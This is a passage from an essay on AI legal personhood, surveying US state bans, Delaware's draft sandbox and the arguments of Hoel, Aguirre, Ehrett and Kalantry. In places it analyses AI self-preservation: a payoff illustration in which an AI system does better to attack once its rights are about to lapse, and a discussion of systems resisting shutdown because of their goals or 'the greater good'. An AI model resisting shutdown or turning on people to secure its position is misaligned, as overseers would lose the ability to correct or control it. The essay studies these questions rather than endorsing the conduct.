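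A sandbox has an expiry date and also produces evidence, but that evidence goes out of date. The agents in Delaware's trial would probably improve a great deal between 2027 and 2029, and the draft lets owners retrain them without telling the state. This keeps the trial current but makes its results harder to interpret, since a company that behaved badly in its first year and well in its second may simply have had a newer model. Financial evidence would outlast evidence about the agents' competence, which would soon be outdated. If a third of the companies in the trial failed and left their suppliers unpaid, the legislature would learn something about its capital rules that would still hold after the models improved.

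AI can also speed up the work of legislating, though drafting is seldom the slow part. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention the physicist David Deutsch's argument that as technological development gets faster, so does people's ability to deal with change. Language models can already compare statutes, draft clauses and look for loopholes. Delaware had a full draft by June 2026, but Quinn found that no legislator had introduced it by 19 November. Drafting tools would not have shortened the EU's argument over whether robots should be persons.

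### Why duties are easier to revise than rights

Much of the objection that legislation is too slow applies to all AI regulation. The AI Act arrived late even though it gives no AI system any rights. The Medicare breach went unreported for months even though everyone agreed that OpenAI, a company, was responsible. Anyone who rejected legal status for AI only because legislation is slow would have to reject most other AI laws too, and would still need some way to deal with the harm.

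The objection has more force against rights than against duties, because the best remedies for slow legislation make a law easy to change. This works well for duties. A regulator could require AI agents to keep more detailed records from next quarter, then reverse the change the quarter after if it turned out to be a mistake. But a right is worth less to its holder if a regulator can withdraw it at the next review.

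An expiry date may be good practice for an ordinary regulation, but it could be dangerous in a law meant to make AI systems feel secure, because it can greatly weaken their incentive to cooperate. In the earlier illustration, each round of trade counted for 90 percent of the one before. Trade without an end date was worth 20 to an AI system and an attack was worth 15, so peace held. If the system's rights expire on a fixed date, the trade remaining with *n* rounds left is worth 20 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). This is 15.4 with 14 rounds left, slightly more than an attack, but 14.9 with 13 left, when the system does better to attack. A legislature could avoid this by renewing the rights well before they expired, provided that the AI system believed it would.

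Expiry dates are no better suited to rights that rest on moral status. If an AI system can suffer, its protection from cruelty should not lapse because a legislature failed to renew a statute in time. But permanent rights are also risky, because a right granted to the systems of 2027 might also cover far more powerful ones in 2029.

One compromise would let the conditions for new rights change often while protecting rights a system already holds. A regulator could tighten the test for signing contracts every year, but a system that had earned money under the old test would keep it and could still enforce the contracts it had made. Legislatures often do this when they change pensions, by letting existing members keep what they have built up. With AI systems, officials would also have to decide whether a model that its developer has retrained since the last review still counts as the same system.

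## Laws that forbid legal personhood for AI

Some US state legislatures have ruled out legal personhood for AI from the start, which avoids the problem of withdrawing rights later. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), Hoel and Aguirre count at least four such states. The statutes support that number, though only Idaho's and Utah's are clearly outright bans.

| State | Law | Governor signed | Operative words |
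|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Code § 5-346 | 31 March 2022 | AI "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho" |
| North Dakota | Century Code § 1-01-49 | April 2023 | "Person" does "not include environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal" |
| Utah | Code § 63G-32-102 | 21 March 2024 | A governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI |
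| Tennessee | Senate Bill 837 | April 2026 | Excludes AI from "human being", "life" and "natural person" |

Utah's ban is the broadest. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) denies legal personhood to eleven things, listing AI first and including weather, plants and astronomical objects. The definitions in Counsel Stack's *Utah Code Ann. § 63G-32-101* (2026) extend the ban to decisions by courts, city councils, rulemaking agencies and the Legislature. The ban covers the kinds of rights and obligations that companies have as well as those that human beings have, so it rules out giving an AI legal status either because that would be useful or because the AI deserves it.

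North Dakota's law only governs how judges read the word "person" in the state's statutes, as Liebman (2026) points out in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*. The original bill went further and would have made an individual's rights "superior and not equal" to those of AI, animals and corporations (North Dakota Legislative Assembly), but legislators dropped this provision before passing the bill.

Tennessee's law is harder to classify because two summaries of it differ. AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) describes it as excluding AI from legal personhood altogether. The same site's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) lists only the three terms in the table. Excluding AI from the term "natural person" would still allow a company-like status.

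These laws are ordinary statutes, so a future legislature can repeal them. They also cannot override federal law, so Utah's statute would be no defence if a federal court accepted the Thirteenth Amendment argument that Solum imagined. The bans therefore mainly restrict state judges, agencies and cities.

### Newer bills

AI was almost an afterthought in the early laws, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. Idaho's law predates ChatGPT, and the public debate was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights. Liebman reports that the law's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

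Bills since 2025 deal with AI directly. Ohio's House Bill 469 may be the most ambitious, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026), a brief for the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that promotes marriage and family life. The bill would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" and deny them "any form of legal personhood". They could not marry, own property or serve as a company's officer, director or manager. The owner or user would be liable for any harm the system caused, unless product liability law made the developer or manufacturer liable. Missouri legislators have considered a close copy, the "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act" (Missouri House of Representatives, *HB 1769*).

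The Oklahoma House passed a ban 94 to 2 in March 2026. The bill reached the Senate's list of pending business in April and got no further, according to PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, has said he will look for ways to revive some of his AI proposals, HPPR reported in *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). In June, The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) also listed pending bills in South Carolina and Washington.

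Kentucky may be the next state to pass such a law. In September 2026 Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative from Lexington, announced a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability, as James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

### What a ban changes

A ban changes very little for someone whom an AI system has already harmed. In Idaho, as elsewhere, the bakery that bought flour with traces of peanut would sue the wholesaler under ordinary contract law. The ban does stop a state court from telling the bakery to collect damages from a machine that owns nothing. But it does not help a victim who cannot prove which company was at fault, so it leaves any liability gap unchanged.

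Other laws deal with responsibility more directly. California now forbids civil defendants to argue that an AI system acted autonomously, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025, *California Law Review*). That rule would help the bakery if the wholesaler tried to blame its agent, and a court could apply it without deciding whether the agent is a person. The criminal half of Camuel's bill has a similar aim.

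The existing bans also do not apply to companies. If the wholesaler lets an AI agent run an ordinary Utah LLC, the company is the legal person and the agent is its tool, so no official has recognised personhood in AI. Idaho's statute is slightly less clear, because its exception for companies covers entities that state law recognised before 1 July 2022 (Justia, *Personhood Status*, 2023). An older form such as the LLC should be covered, but a form created later might not be. Liebman cites Linda Halsey's argument that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the legal personhood of AI-operated companies.

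A company from another state raises the same question. Suppose Delaware passes its draft and one of its AI-run companies starts selling flour in North Dakota. North Dakota's *Other general definitions* treats organisations as persons, and it counts a "foreign" LLC and "any legal or commercial entity" as organisations. In American company law, "foreign" includes companies from other states. The company could therefore sign contracts and defend lawsuits in North Dakota even though the AI managing it could not. American courts also generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal management, so a state that wanted to keep such companies out would need a separate rule about who may do business there.

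Ohio's bill goes further by barring AI systems from management, but the ban might not apply to companies from other states either. Even in Ohio, a human manager could approve whatever the agent recommended without reading it. According to Ehrett, the bill would also make parent companies liable for harm by a subsidiary's AI only if there was evidence of intentional wrongdoing. If the wholesaler sold its flour through an Ohio subsidiary, the bakery could lose whatever the subsidiary could not pay, as under the less generous reading of Delaware's draft. Forbidding AI personhood does not remove the liability shield, which belongs to the company.

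The bans are a bigger obstacle to proposals that would give AI agents legal duties. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind treat personhood as a bundle, as Kurki does, and think societies can take it apart to solve particular problems. Utah's ban refers to the whole bundle and does not specify how much of it amounts to personhood. If a Utah agency ordered AI agents to keep records, a company might object that the agency had recognised AI as having an obligation. The agency could avoid the dispute by placing the duty on the company.

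### Why legislators passed the bans

Kalantry asked how Idaho and Utah could treat embryos as people while denying that AI could ever be a person, since embryos and AI have both been described as potential people. She read the legislative history of both bans, emailed Nichols and interviewed Walt Brooks, who sponsored Utah's. She concluded that the legislators based personhood on genetics, counting all genetic human beings, including embryos, and only genetic human beings as people.

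Brooks told the Utah legislature that "a person is a person, and a tree is not", and told Kalantry that AI might develop humanlike features but still would not be people. The statute supports her reading, because it defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. But companies have no genes, and both states carefully preserved their personhood. Kalantry argues that a rule with such a large unexplained exception is arbitrary.

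The evidence comes from only two sponsors, and Nichols's email fits the theory less well. She gave a religious reason, that natural rights come from "human dignity and the Creator—not algorithms", and a practical one, the fear of confusion in courts and contracts. Liebman sees the laws as a conservative backlash against movements for animal rights and the rights of nature. The Utah Senate's vote fits that account, since the ban passed 19 to 6 along party lines, according to KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback*.

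The newer bills have different supporters and different reasons from the first two bans, and genetics explains them less well. Oklahoma's bill passed the House almost unanimously, and Kentucky's comes from a Democrat. Maynard said that AI should "assist humans, not replace human responsibility" in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026). Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* reports that he also worried about people trying to marry AI companions, and said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer.

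Kalantry would also refuse AI systems personhood, but for reasons that could change. Under a test she borrows from the legal scholar Jessica Berg, personhood depends on whether the candidate has morally relevant interests, such as an interest in not suffering, and whether personhood would serve society. Companies meet the second criterion. Kalantry thinks today's AI meets neither. She also doubts that developers need protection from lawsuits to keep innovating, since they are already moving fast with enormous funding.

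### The case for refusal

Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Aguirre, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, make a fuller case than the legislators did. They do not rely on genetics, and Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, rejects ruling out personhood merely because a system runs on silicon. They ask separately whether AI systems deserve the status of natural persons and whether it would be wise to make them juridical persons. Pope Innocent IV drew this distinction in a commentary of 1250, holding that a monastery could have some rights but not the same kind as a human being, because it had no soul.

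Hoel and Aguirre argue that to deserve natural personhood, an AI system would need a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes experiences that are good or bad for it, such as joy and pain. They think today's neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, given how the networks are built. Even if the networks were conscious, they argue, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness, because a frontier system works more like a swarm than like one individual. A human being who wakes up in the morning is the same person who fell asleep, but a thousand instances of a model may have no single subject that could hold a right.

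The point about swarms is the stronger of the two because it does not depend on knowing which systems are conscious. It is a good reason not to give a swarm the rights of a single person, and it is consistent with the difficulty officials would have in counting AI systems. But it does not show that a swarm needs no protection, because if short-lived instances could suffer, their suffering would still matter.

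The claim about how the networks are built is less certain. Hoel acknowledges in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) that there are hundreds of theories of consciousness and no consensus on any of them. Some researchers combine many theories into a single probability that a system is conscious, but he notes that in the latest such model this probability ranges from 1 to 80 percent depending on the assumptions.

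Their case against juridical personhood is that giving AI systems powers like those of companies would lead to wider ones. At America's founding, each company had only the powers in its charter. Courts gradually gave companies more rights, and Ehrett singles out the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United*, which protected their political spending. An AI agent in charge of a company could use all the rights companies have gained over two centuries, including the right to spend money on elections. Hoel adds that people find it much easier to see an AI system as a person than to see a company as one, and that an AI system can argue for its own rights.

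Limited legal status does not inevitably lead to wider rights, since companies have been legal persons for centuries and still cannot vote. But election spending by companies is a serious reason for concern. Supporters of limited status say that a legislature could let an AI-run company make contracts and own property while withholding political rights. In the United States a legislature may not have that choice, because the Constitution protects a company's political speech even if the state that created the company objects. Delaware's draft has a different safeguard. It lets the human-controlled owner close the company at any time, which works as long as the owner monitors what the company does.

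Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons keep control of AI systems and that developers build systems with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. They also want AI systems to be registered and their decisions to be readable by humans in court, so that nobody can use AI to avoid liability.

A state that followed Hoel and Aguirre's advice would avoid hearings about which AI systems deserved rights, but it would still need much of the administration that critics call unworkable. A register would need clerks and rules for counting AI systems whether or not those systems were legal persons, and someone would have to check that a human was really in control.

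### Machines built not to feel

The most unusual recommendation is to build "qualiaphobic" AI, meaning AI designed to resist becoming conscious. Hoel first sorts theories of consciousness by whether they rely on evidence about a system's internal workings, its behaviour, or both.

He then considers a giant lookup table that stores a reply to every possible input. It might converse intelligently, but it has almost no internal workings, so any theory that requires them could not count it as conscious. That leaves only theories based purely on behaviour, whose problems Hoel thinks may be insurmountable. The closer engineers can bring a neural network to such a table, the fewer theories could apply to it. They could also break up whatever might unify its experience, or design it to fail the conditions of the most popular theories.

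If this worked, refusing personhood would wrong nobody. Hoel also expects safety to improve, because a system that knew it was not conscious would have no moral reason of its own to resist being shut down. That benefit is doubtful because, as Kurki described, having a goal gives a system a reason to avoid being disabled, whether or not it has feelings. Hoel concedes in a footnote that such a system might still resist for unselfish reasons, such as the greater good. A table with an answer to everything would be astronomically large, so the method depends on how closely a useful network can resemble one.

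### What status might do to people

Ehrett's brief is less concerned with what AI systems are than with what their status would do to human beings. He predicts four harms:

- Companies would find it easier to escape liability.
- AI developers would gain political power.
- More people would replace human relationships with artificial ones.
- Society would come to value people with intellectual disabilities less.

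His evidence on liability comes from a lawsuit against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters and celebrities. A teenager killed himself after using the service, and his parents sued in 2024. The company's lawyers argued that the First Amendment protects speech whatever its source, but Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech". The case shows how AI could gain something like rights through its owner. It also shows a limit of the state bans, since a company can make this argument without asking anyone to recognise its chatbot as a person.

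The political harm could arise even if AI systems held rights of their own. An AI system cannot exist without its developer's data centres, so Ehrett expects the developer to become its guardian and speak for its interests in public. An independent guardian would reduce this danger, but the developer would still control the hardware.

The other two predictions are weaker. Ehrett cites a survey in which a quarter of young American adults believed that AI could replace real-life romance. No state recognised AI systems as persons at the time, so it is unclear how much a change in the law would add to this belief. The worry about disability applies to tests of intelligence, like the one Forrest favours, but not to a status based on the capacity to suffer or to company-style status, which requires no such test.

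Ehrett wants courts and legislators to treat AI as a tool and apply product liability law to it. He supports the aims of Ohio's bill but criticises its drafting. He says its definition of AI is so broad that it seems to cover pocket calculators. He also points out that no legislature has felt the need to declare that hammers are not persons, and argues that denying that AI systems are conscious implies that they might be.

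### If the ban turns out to be wrong

The Regulatory Review objects that these laws close the question permanently while research on AI minds is still coming out. It also notes that Anthropic calls its own model's moral status "deeply uncertain". Forrest points out that the law has at times made personhood depend on race and gender. This history shows that legislatures can badly misjudge who deserves protection, though the people they excluded were human beings who could plainly suffer, and nobody knows whether any AI system can.

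A legislature can repeal its own ban on AI personhood, but an AI system that came to deserve protection could not easily ask for a repeal, because it would have no vote and no standing to sue. Liebman notes that judges in animal personhood cases have repeatedly told campaigners to take their claims to the legislature. Utah's legislature has already ruled out personhood for both animals and AI, and judges there may not grant it. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), the Nonhuman Rights Project asks a Utah court to strike the law down as vague and unconstitutional. The group, which also represented the chimpanzees Tommy and Kiko, is an animal welfare organisation, so AI systems would benefit only incidentally if it won.

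The harm a mistaken ban would do depends on its wording. Utah's law also denies personhood to nonhuman animals, yet cruelty laws still protect dogs there. The state could likewise forbid people to torment an AI system without making the system a person. Ohio's bill would make this harder by declaring AI systems nonsentient for all purposes of state law. Judges and agencies would then have to assume that no AI system could suffer, whatever scientists had found. The bill's definition of AI covers any system that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions", so the assumption would also apply to future systems.

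A legislature could refuse AI systems personhood now and still leave room to correct a mistake, by leaving any statement about consciousness out of the ban and giving it an expiry date. Legislators would then have to look at the evidence again. An expiry date does not undermine a ban the way it undermines a grant of rights.

Hoel would object that recognising AI systems later would still be dangerous, because rights inherently give their holders some freedom from control. Alexander and Simon's off-switch partly answers this objection. Hoel and Aguirre would rather prevent the problem by building only systems that cannot be wronged. The four states' bans don't require developers to do that, so they apply equally to systems that feel nothing and to those that might feel something.
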